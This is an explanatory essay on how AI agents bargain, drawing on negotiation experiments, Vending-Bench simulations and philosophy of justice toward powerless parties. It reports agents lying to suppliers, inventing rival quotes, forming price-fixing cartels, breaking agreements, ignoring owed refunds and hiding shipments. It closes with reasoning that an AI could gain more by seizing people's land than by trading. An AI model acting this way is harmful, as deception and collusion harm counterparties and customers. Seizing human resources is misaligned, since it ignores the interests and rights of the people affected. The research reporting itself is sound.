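| **Qwen3-Max** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

The buyer's share ranges from 38% to 91%, a wider spread than differences in patience produced in the core negotiations. Qwen3-Max got more as a buyer, and less as a seller, than either rival did against the same opponent. Because the outcome favoured the buyer whichever side it acted for, a firm could gain by using it for purchasing and lose by using it for sales.

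Liang and Xu consider Gemini-3-Pro the strongest of the three models because it averaged 66.7% of the profit as a buyer against the other two. That average is partly due to its opponents, since half of those negotiations were against Qwen3-Max, the most generous seller. Gemini also beat GPT-5.2 in both roles, getting 54.3% as the buyer and 57.0% as the seller. It usually opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the profit.

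Capability was a better guide to who would get more among models from the same provider. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2%. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer, so the stronger model got more than half in either role. It also held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer as a seller. Across providers, capability ranking did not predict which model would get more.

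Messages explain only some of these differences. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange offers but no text, the order of the providers stayed the same. Five of the nine models divided the profit as before, while the other four shifted towards either the buyer or the seller. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

Tone may matter more for whether agents reach a deal at all. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that took part in 182,812 negotiations. According to a summary by Shah and colleagues, warm agents reached agreement more often and were better at creating value. People who asked for warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. Warmth is not leverage, because the other side could get the same things from a cold agent.

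### Slow deals and deals that lose money

Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the core negotiations. They realised 95.4% of the possible profit before discounting for delay, but only 66.2% after it, because they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The most capable models found the best quantities but took the longest. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the profit before discounting and 50.8% after it.

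Agents exchange offers in seconds, so a discount factor of 0.9 or less per round would greatly exaggerate the cost of delay for most firms. Liang and Xu treat such low discount factors as a stress test. Delays would be expensive if, for example, each round needed a manager's approval.

AI agents sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than refusing would, unlike the parties in bargaining theory. Among the least capable models, 19.2% of agreements left one side with an expected loss, although the instructions forbade this. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the most capable models. For GPT-4o-mini alone, it was 36.2%. In one case, a buyer paid $2,400 for goods it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and said the price left it a small profit. In another, a seller whose costs were $1,350 offered 45 units for $900 and said this covered its costs.

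*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also reports that frontier models accept loss-making deals and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, never agreed to a price when no deal could benefit both sides. Harder arithmetic may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent its reservation value as a single number to compare with the price, whereas Liang and Xu's buyers, who made most of the errors, had to calculate theirs from uncertain demand. A firm could therefore prevent many such losses by having ordinary software check the profit before the agent accepts a deal.

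### Patience as a setting

An AI agent's owner can choose how patient the agent acts, whatever delay costs the firm, while a human negotiator's patience depends on their circumstances. Liang and Xu tested agents with discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 against a counterpart with a discount factor of 0.9, and calculated what the owner would have earned at its true discount factor.

When the owner's true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models earned the most on average as sellers if they were given that true value. As buyers, five of the nine earned more with a lower value. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 and GPT-5-mini 234 by acting as though the factor were 0.7. Bargaining theory would predict that buyers earn less this way. In the core negotiations, lowering the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 left its average share almost unchanged and shortened the talks from an average of 3.39 rounds to 3.09,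 which may partly explain the gains. An owner could therefore save time and still get nearly the same terms.

When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine selling models earned more by claiming 0.9. This exaggeration created perceived leverage in an experiment where the counterpart's instructions presented the false figure as fact. Firms that negotiate with each other have no such trusted source, so a buyer may dismiss the claim as a bluff any seller could make. Liang and Xu also changed only one side's setting at a time and did not study what happens when both owners adjust theirs.

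### Invented alternatives and misleading claims

Models sometimes invent leverage without being told to. In the original house sale, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. The agents did this more often when they had no details of the house to argue about. Another language model labeled each turn to produce these rates, and human reviewers agreed only moderately with such labels, so the small difference between models and people is uncertain. The study does not establish whether inventing an alternative led to a better price.

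Agents also make false claims about the size or fairness of a deal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) describes a negotiation in which GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its counterpart objected, and they reached a more even agreement. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but a Gemini model challenged the claim and secured a trade with the largest possible total gain. Agents may therefore correct false claims that they can check, but a claim about an alternative outside the negotiation is much harder to check than the arithmetic of an offer.

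### When agents know each other's values

If bluffing works because reservation values are hidden, one might expect revealing them to help. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by comparing how ten recent models negotiated with rough information about the other side and with exact knowledge of its costs and values. The models mostly played against copies of themselves.

In one game, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single item. The simplest version allows one offer and one reply, as in the ultimatum game. With rough information, the two sides know only whether a price exists that would benefit both. With exact information, the proposer knows how little the other side would accept. In completed deals, GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got an average of 68.8% of the surplus with rough information and 97.3% with exact information. Sellers that could only reply got 27.4% and 0.4%, respectively.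 The proposer made the only offer in both conditions, but it could take full advantage of this only with exact information.

Several models reached more even splits when they had more rounds of talk. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0, when one side got everything, to 1 for an even split. With exact information, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.24 when there was one offer and 0.92 when the agents could exchange six messages. GPT-6 Sol went from 0.06 to 0.83. Delay carried no penalty in this game, so in theory whoever made the last offer could still have taken nearly everything. Claude Opus 5.5 also took almost everything in the hold-up game, where the buyer made a single offer. How it uses this kind of leverage seems to depend heavily on whether the agents can exchange offers.

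Grok 4.7 did not become more even-handed in this way. With six messages, exact information raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered the average score of its agreements from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly the score of a 95-to-5 split. GPT-5.1 often waited to make the last possible offer, doing so in 56.7% of negotiations with exact information and 16.7% with rough information. In that offer, it usually demanded more than it had before.

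Exact information caused the greatest losses in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submits one price without talking to the others, and a pair trades only if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price. Suppose a product costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If both know this and each tries to keep three quarters of the gain, the seller asks for 70 and the buyer bids 50, so they don't trade and lose the whole gain of 40. Their demands are incompatible in the same way as when the Provider and the Client both commit to demanding 70 out of 100.

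Agents realised less of the possible gains from trade when they knew the exact values and costs than when they knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Claude Opus 5.5's share fell from 94.6% with rankings to 64.1% with exact figures, Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.1's from 98.9% to 91.0%. All six pairings of different models that the researchers tested also did worse with exact figures. Sellers of every model asked for more above their costs when they had this information. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that hidden values can prevent good trades, but here the agents lost trades because they knew how much the other side could concede.

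Exact information had mixed effects when two agents traded quantities of two resources. GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, partly because its agents made more counteroffers that increased their own share at the expense of the total. When the second agent had better opportunities to make such counteroffers, exact information raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5's total rose from 72.1% to 85.6% because its agents found better trades. With ten resources, where good trades are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact information.

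In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents given information about their partner's preferences understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better terms. They tended to concede what the partner wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the agreement.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, which looked for the trade with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum. On the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better when they knew only each other's rankings than when they knew exact values. Exact values probably helped the mediator because it had no share of its own to increase.

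## Stronger and weaker AI agents in markets

A person with a weak AI agent may get poor terms despite having as much to offer as everyone else. In the weighted version of Nash's bargaining formula, parties in equal positions can get unequal shares, and a difference between their agents is one possible reason. This advantage is different from leverage, because a better model adds nothing that its owner can give or withhold. Several experiments have tested whether more capable models get better terms. In other experiments, agents were given a goal and chose their own tactics, and some lied about their alternatives or tried to make rivals dependent on them.

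### The same goods with different agents

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a trial with 69 of its employees, as four parallel copies of one market. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent with instructions drawn from the interview then traded for them, and nobody could intervene. Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges of goods.

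Each person had the same belongings and wishes in every market, and models were assigned to people at random. A consistent gap between the two groups should therefore come from the model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
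| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price received as a seller, all four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, all four markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals are a large advantage, since the average person in the real market took part in about 5.4, counting both purchases and sales. By these estimates, an item would cost about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku represented the seller, and $65 for the same bike when Opus did.

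Anthropic warns that the price estimates could be too high, because agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. It also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of this $5.55 gap probably arose because the two groups bought different things, since the buyer's model changed the price of the same item by only $2.45.

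People with Haiku did not reliably notice that they had done worse. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, so the rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, statistical significance would have required about 20 to prefer Opus, so some may well have sensed a difference.

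An ordinary customer would find it even harder to notice that their agent is costing them money, because these participants could compare results from all four markets and a customer sees only one. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, cooperation rose under most mechanisms as users switched to the models that earned more, but people who cannot tell that they are losing money have no reason to switch.

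Project Deal is good evidence about the disadvantage of having a weaker agent among people whose positions were otherwise equal. It provides little evidence about parties with less leverage, because the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, each had $100 to spend, and nobody needed to sell.

### Hard bargaining and missing information

Some participants asked for a particular negotiating style. One told the interviewer to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.275). Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid about $0.56 more than others, which was also not a significant difference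 (p = 0.778).

These results do not rule out a benefit from hard bargaining. The estimate for buyers has a margin of error of about $4 either way, so the true saving could be as large as the one from using Opus. Participants also chose their own style, so the aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects results.

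In Project Swap, the later book exchange, Anthropic tested instructions more thoroughly by re-running every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected what an agent obtained more than the instructions did, although telling agents to look after everyone made them more willing to accept a lower-ranked book.

An agent's whole strategy may matter more than a remark about style. In the negotiation contest that Vaccaro and colleagues held, one agent, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the contest, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it reached few deals and struggled to get much for itself. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what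 it learned to extract as much value as it could. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming a share of their value. The winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out how much each issue mattered and at what point it would walk away.

The agents that abandoned The Art of the Deal could bear the consequences of walking away, unlike a party that urgently needs a deal.

An agent can also be weak because it has too little information about its owner. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and their agent tried to reproduce the ranking after a five-minute chat. Agents put 61% of the pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the participants, and less because of how the agents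 traded.

An agent that misjudges how much its owner wants something has the wrong reservation value, so it may refuse good deals or accept bad ones however well it bargains. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Owners who have time to brief their agents properly could therefore do better than owners who don't, even if both use the same model.

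### Separating skill from position

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and others, simulated markets in which both consumers and merchants use agents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than if the agents had been equally capable, while sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. These losses may be closer in size than they look, because the first is a percentage of the price and the second is a percentage of the profit. If a shop buys a phone for $900 and sells it for $1,000, a $14 discount costs the shop 14% of its profit but is only 1.4% of the price.

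Besides bargaining poorly, buyers' agents could exceed their budgets. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but agreed to pay $900, which was $400 over budget.

To compare models fairly, researchers have to separate an agent's skill from the position it starts in. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, did this with exercises adapted from business-school courses, such as haggling over a price or agreeing the terms of a job. They tested 13 models and recorded more than 25,000 negotiations. When two different models met, they played each scenario six times in each arrangement of roles. Both sides had private outside options, and the researchers measured what share of the surplus above those options each side obtained. They then fitted this formula to the results:

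expected share of agent A = L(skill of A − skill of B + first-speaker effect + role effect),

where L(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, with L(0) equal to one half.

Suppose that A's skill is 0.5 higher than B's and that speaking first makes no difference. In a neutral role, A can expect L(0.5), or about 62% of the surplus. If A's role carries a disadvantage of 0.5, this cancels A's advantage in skill, and A can expect half. An agent whose skill is 0.5 lower than its opponent's and whose role carries the same disadvantage can expect L(−1), or about 27%. Because the formula assumes that skill has the same effect in every role, it cannot be used to test whether a good agent helps a weak party more than a strong one.

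In a price-only scenario, GPT-5 was clearly the best of the 13 models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ERNIE 4.5 lagged behind. Zhu and colleagues then added software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. In scenarios with several issues, the software moved ERNIE from twelfth place to seventh, while the best models gained much less.

The software also helped some models find better deals. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, they realised 80.0% of the largest possible surplus without it and 90.3% with it. Pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. GPT-5 improved only from 96.0% to 97.0%. Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal, therefore did worse than trained people without the software and better with it. Part of a weak agent's disadvantage comes from poor organisation, which its owner can correct without paying for a better model.

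*PieArena* probably understates how badly a weak agent can do. To enter, a model had to walk away reliably when no profitable deal existed, which excluded the agents most likely to lose their owners' money.

Liang and Xu found that capability did not decide the split between models from different companies, so Opus's advantage over Haiku may not extend to them. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale University announced another analysis in December 2026, covering 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but did not name the models or say which did best in the announcement.

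### Agents in supplier negotiations

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to GlobeNewswire. Walmart has used Pactum's software. Adoption shows that the firms find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how well the agents bargain. A company as large as Walmart has so much leverage that many suppliers would make concessions even if it used a web form instead of an agent. An agent can also save money just by renegotiating small contracts that no employee had time for.

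A saving announced by the buyer or the software's vendor would combine all of these effects. To isolate the agent's skill, a firm would have to randomly assign similar suppliers to the agent or to human buyers, much as Anthropic assigned people to Opus and Haiku. Learning how the suppliers fared would also require knowing their costs and alternatives, which they have good reason to hide from Walmart.

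Stanford HAI warns that suppliers with few resources could lose millions as large companies automate these negotiations. This figure is a projection, and the loss of up to 14% comes from simulated deals. The concern is still reasonable because a small supplier may depend on one large customer and also have the weaker agent, and those disadvantages add up in the *PieArena* formula.

### Tactics that agents choose for themselves

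In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its only goal is to finish with as much money as possible. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it sets prices, answers customers and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another and trade. Each knows its rivals are AI agents but not which models they are.

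In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in this Arena. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched the lower price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on any.

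This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and matching the price was a very weak punishment. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day and split sales evenly when their prices are equal.

1. Under the agreement, each machine sells 30 bottles at a profit of $0.65, which makes $19.50 a day.
2. A machine that undercuts the others by a cent sells all 90 at a profit of $0.64, which makes $57.60. It gains $38.10 that day.
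3. Once the others match it, each machine makes $19.20. The cheat now loses only $0.30 a day compared with the agreement, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one.

If the others instead cut their price to $1.50 and the cheating agent had to follow, it would lose $19.50 a day, erasing its gain within two days. The threat of a price war is strong enough to sustain the agreement, but the agents that start one lose just as much. The simulated customers would be better off without the agreement.

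Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus broke the most agreements but finished with less money than Sol. TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire report gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, about $7,000 for Opus and about $3,200 for Kimi. Kimi's low balance does not prove that the other two exploited it, because Kimi may have been worse at running a vending machine.

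Opus also created its own leverage. It began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and offered them discounts only if they kept their retail prices at levels that suited Opus. If they refused, it threatened a price war. The price war was a threat in the narrower sense, whereas withholding the discount would only have been a refusal to trade. Claude Fable 5 had developed a similar plan earlier. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model writes of profiting from sales to a competitor "while locking him into a dependent relationship". A rival that buys from Fable and has lost touch with other suppliers has a worse outside option, so Fable could dictate its prices.

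The agents mostly relied on perceived leverage when negotiating with suppliers. Opus 5 invented cheaper quotes from rival suppliers to bring down wholesale prices, and Fable 5 claimed to have a lower offer from another distributor. The reports do not compare negotiations with and without a false quote, so they cannot show how the lies affected prices.

Agents also lie in ordinary negotiations. In *PieArena*, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or slightly above. xAI's Grok 4 still beat the business students at finding valuable deals, so an agent can be good at finding them without lying often.

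Behaviour in Vending-Bench changes considerably from one model version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception of this kind in Opus 4.8, which also formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. Fable 5 then went back to deceptive tactics, and in the company's other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three new models tested by September colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

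The September results also provide a rough test of whether strong agents take more from weak ones when they compete. The table compares each model's average final balance when running a machine alone with its average in the Arena.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

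The weakest agent lost the least from competition, and the gap between it and the strongest agent narrowed. If the strongest agent had exploited the others, it would probably have lost the least. GPT-6 Sol still won three of the four Arena games, apparently because it ran its business better, and there was no sign that it gained at its rivals' expense. Four games are too few to settle whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones, and the Arena may differ from the single-machine test in ways other than competition.

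Observers disagree about how far these results apply to real businesses. The models in the July test knew that they were in a simulation, and the researchers regarded the results as individual observations, too few to compare models confidently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation does not prove Opus would act the same way in a live system. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do. The rules also matter, because an agent whose only goal is money, under a management that never responds to complaints, has little reason to keep its word except that the other side might retaliate.

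The simulated customers had even less leverage than the suppliers and rivals. When Opus 5 ran a machine alone, it never lied to customers directly, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed them. Customers who have already paid cannot withhold the money, so this is what one would expect if agents keep their obligations only when the other side can enforce them. But having some leverage did not reliably protect suppliers and rivals either. Opus lied to suppliers, who could have stopped delivering, and broke promises to rivals, who could have started a price war.

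## Parties with nothing to offer or withhold

Opus 5's customers could not get refunds, but they could stop buying from its machine. A Client whose data are worthless and that cannot harm the Provider does not have even that option. A Provider that cares only about money would keep the whole 100, but bargaining theory does not settle whether that would wrong the Client. One philosophical tradition holds that justice applies only between parties that each gain from it. Similar reasoning now appears in arguments about people and advanced AI, where either side could turn out to be powerless.

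### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a species that lives among people and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist them. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could own nothing.

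On Hume's account, people accept rules of justice, such as a rule against taking others' property, because they gain more from others' restraint than they lose from their own. He describes three circumstances in which this would not be true. In a war of all against all, keeping the rules would protect nobody. If every human being could survive and reproduce in complete isolation, the rules would have nothing to regulate. People living among powerless creatures could take whatever they liked without harm to themselves, so a rule against taking it would bring them no benefit.

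Gentle treatment might look the same as justice for years, but only justice would entitle Hume's creatures to keep their food when people wanted it. Without it, they keep their food only by permission, since people's compassion and kindness are "the only check" on what people do.

According to *Hume on Resentment*, Hume's passage makes justice depend on people being equal, to some degree, in their ability to make others feel their resentment. Being useful is then not enough. Creatures that could carry water would be valuable, but if they could not refuse to work, they would have no leverage, and people could order them to carry it without pay.

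Hume's own examples fit the thought experiment to different degrees. He thinks animals are plainly in this position. Europeans, he writes, were tempted to "imagine" that they stood in the same relation to American Indians, and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. His wording suggests that they underestimated the Indians, and that a party could lose the protection of justice merely because others thought it had little leverage. He also says that men, when united, have the physical force to deny women all property, but that women can commonly break up this alliance, so a party that could never defeat its opponents together may still gain leverage by dividing them.

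One weakness in Hume's argument is that a rule against plunder would be extremely useful to the creatures, though not to the people who would have to obey it. His conclusion therefore follows if a rule of justice must give the strong a reason to obey it, but not if the benefit to the weak also counts.

### Morality as mutual advantage

Hume kept compassion as a separate source of duties. Eggers's *Applied ethics* defines *contractarianism* as the view that moral norms are justified only if self-interested, rational people would agree to them because each is better off with them than without them. The philosopher David Gauthier gave this view its most detailed modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare and tried to show that they would still have reason to be moral, for example by keeping their word.

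Gauthier's parties first bargain over the gains from cooperation. Each measures its concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and they choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. No party may start from a position it improved by making another worse off. For example, a Provider may not ruin the Client's business and then use the resulting situation as the disagreement point.

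Gauthier then asked why anyone would keep the agreement. He answered that people do better as *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate too, even when they would gain more by cheating. To see how this could work in the earlier dilemma, suppose that half of all agents are constrained maximisers, the rest always cheat, and agents meet at random. Each side gets 50 if both are honest and 20 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 80 and the victim gets 0.

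1. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and cooperate. Otherwise both cheat. Each averages 44.
2. When one meets a cheat, it mistakes the cheat for an honest partner 20% of the time. The constrained maximiser then averages 16 and the cheat 32.
3. Two cheats get 20 each. Over all meetings, a constrained maximiser averages 30 and a cheat 26.

If constrained maximisers mistook cheats for honest partners 40% of the time, their average would fall to 28 and the cheats' would rise to 32. The argument therefore works only if agents can read one another's dispositions fairly well. Unlike direct reciprocity, it does not depend on the same two parties meeting again.

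A Client with nothing to contribute gains nothing from Gauthier's argument. A constrained maximiser restrains itself to obtain the benefits of cooperation, and this Client offers none. Even Gauthier's rule against bargaining from a position gained by plunder applies only where the parties can expect to cooperate. He accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

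### Obligations without bargaining power

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry accepts much of Hume's account as a description. He thinks it explains why victors killed and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples, and how humans treat animals. But he denies that it justifies any of this. He distinguishes what rational parties would agree to for their own advantage from what an impartial judge could accept.

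One way to represent impartiality is to imagine people choosing rules without knowing who they will be, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Barry sees no reason in principle to exclude animals from such a choice, which is why his title mentions an ark. But he doubts that it helps to ask what rules someone would choose if they might turn out to be a cat or a flea. People who concede that bears suffer from bear-baiting already have grounds to condemn it. Giving animals' interests almost any weight is enough to condemn much of what people do to them, without weighing a bear's pain precisely against a person's.

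In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that whether a person can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its cooperation. Someone who cannot read may be a full contributor in a farming village but almost unemployable in a city of offices. If justice covers only contributors, it provides no basis for choosing between schemes of cooperation, even though that choice affects who will be able to contribute. Buchanan proposed basing at least some rights on features of the individual other than the power to benefit or harm others.

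In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social-contract theories confuse those who design the rules with those the rules are for. Only beings that can reason and negotiate can design the rules, but the rules can also protect animals and people with severe mental disabilities. Nussbaum starts instead from what each creature needs to live with dignity.

Gauthier's first reply is that powerless parties often matter to somebody with leverage. Parents will not join a scheme that leaves their disabled child unprotected, and an owner will object if somebody injures a pet. But this protection depends on whom the powerful care about. David Richards made a similar proposal that relied on people's general sympathy with animals. Barry answers that this sympathy goes mainly to pets and petlike animals. He adds that most of the suffering people inflict on animals is a side effect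 of pursuing profit or publications, so a dislike of cruelty done for its own sake would not stop it.

Gauthier could also point out that the strong may become weak. Suppose treating a powerless party decently lowers a strong party's payoff by 2 a round and raises the powerless party's by 20. Agents that do not know which position they will occupy gain on average from a rule requiring decent treatment if each has more than about a 9% chance of being powerless. This argument applies well to illness and old age, but not to animals, whose position no human will occupy. A party that becomes confident of staying strong also has a reason to drop the rule.

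A subtler reply is that a Provider may benefit from treating everyone decently. If partners judge it partly by how it treats those who cannot retaliate, exploiting them may lose it business elsewhere. This incentive depends on observers being unable to tell a ruthless agent from one that is ruthless only to the powerless. Observers who can tell the difference, and who are confident of their own power, have little reason to object to the second kind.

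These replies protect many weak parties, but not one that nobody powerful cares about or expects to trade places with. Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum can say that such a party has claims, but they cannot guarantee that a Provider indifferent to those claims will respect them, which is the problem Gauthier set out to solve. People are not wholly indifferent, though, and in one version of the ultimatum game they offered more to recipients with no power than to those with a little.

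### Ants, people and advanced AI

Some people suggest that a very powerful AI system would trade with humans instead of killing them. A common reply is that people do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this reply rests on a misunderstanding of ants.

Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of tall buildings. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 of sugar, and guesses that $5 might be enough to draw them away from foraging. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. People could not take this labour by force, because killing the ants would yield only dirt and scraps of food.

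Grace concludes that people cannot trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and stable identity needed to keep a bargain. An AI system that can talk to people does not face this communication problem, even if it is far more intelligent than they are, because useful bargains often need only simple ideas.

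Even if people could communicate with ants, trade would require ants to offer something worth more than the cost of feeding them. Grace's figures indicate that they could, since ants have skills that people lack and cost almost nothing to feed. Grace concedes that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything people can. Some critics go further, arguing that humans would be the best tool for very few goals, so a system indifferent to human welfare would eventually replace them. Others reply that AI systems still depend on people for everything they do, and that nobody has explained how the systems would end this dependence.

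Communication can also help the strong side without helping the weak one. In one of Grace's examples, people tell ants to leave a house or be killed. Ants that understood this could survive, but only by obeying a threat. Hume's creatures could presumably understand orders, which is partly why they would be useful as servants.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

A party that is worse than another at every task can still have something to offer. Economists explain this with *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a task while giving up less of something else than another party would. For example, a person who is worse than an AI system at both producing designs and carrying out inspections can still usefully offer inspections if the person gives up fewer designs for each inspection than the AI system would.

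| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten times as many designs per inspection as the other party does. Any exchange rate between 0.2 and 2 designs per inspection benefits both sides. Suppose they agree on 1.

1. The person spends an hour on 5 inspections that the AI would otherwise have done, which frees six minutes of the AI's time.
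2. The AI completes 10 more designs in those six minutes.
3. It pays the person 5 of them and keeps 5. Working alone, the person would have produced 1.

There are gains from trade whenever the two sides would give up different amounts of other work to do the same task and trading itself uses no time or other resources. But if the AI needs more than six minutes to brief the person and check an hour of their work, it does better to carry out the inspections itself.

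The theory also implies a ceiling on the wage. An hour of the person's work saves the AI six minutes, so the AI will never pay more for that hour than six minutes of its own time is worth. If an hour of AI time is worth $200, the ceiling is $20. If anybody can run another copy for $2 an hour, the ceiling is 20 cents. The ratios in the table are the same in both cases, and trade still benefits both sides, but nobody can live on 20 cents an hour. Grace's ants could live well on their wage because they eat so little.

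Comparative advantage also does not show that the AI will prefer trade to theft, because the calculation assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose the AI could produce 40 more designs an hour with the person's land and electricity, but only 5 more by trading. Seizing the land and electricity would then gain it 35 more designs an hour than trade. Even if the AI lost the equivalent of 3,500 designs in the fight, it would make up the loss in 100 hours.

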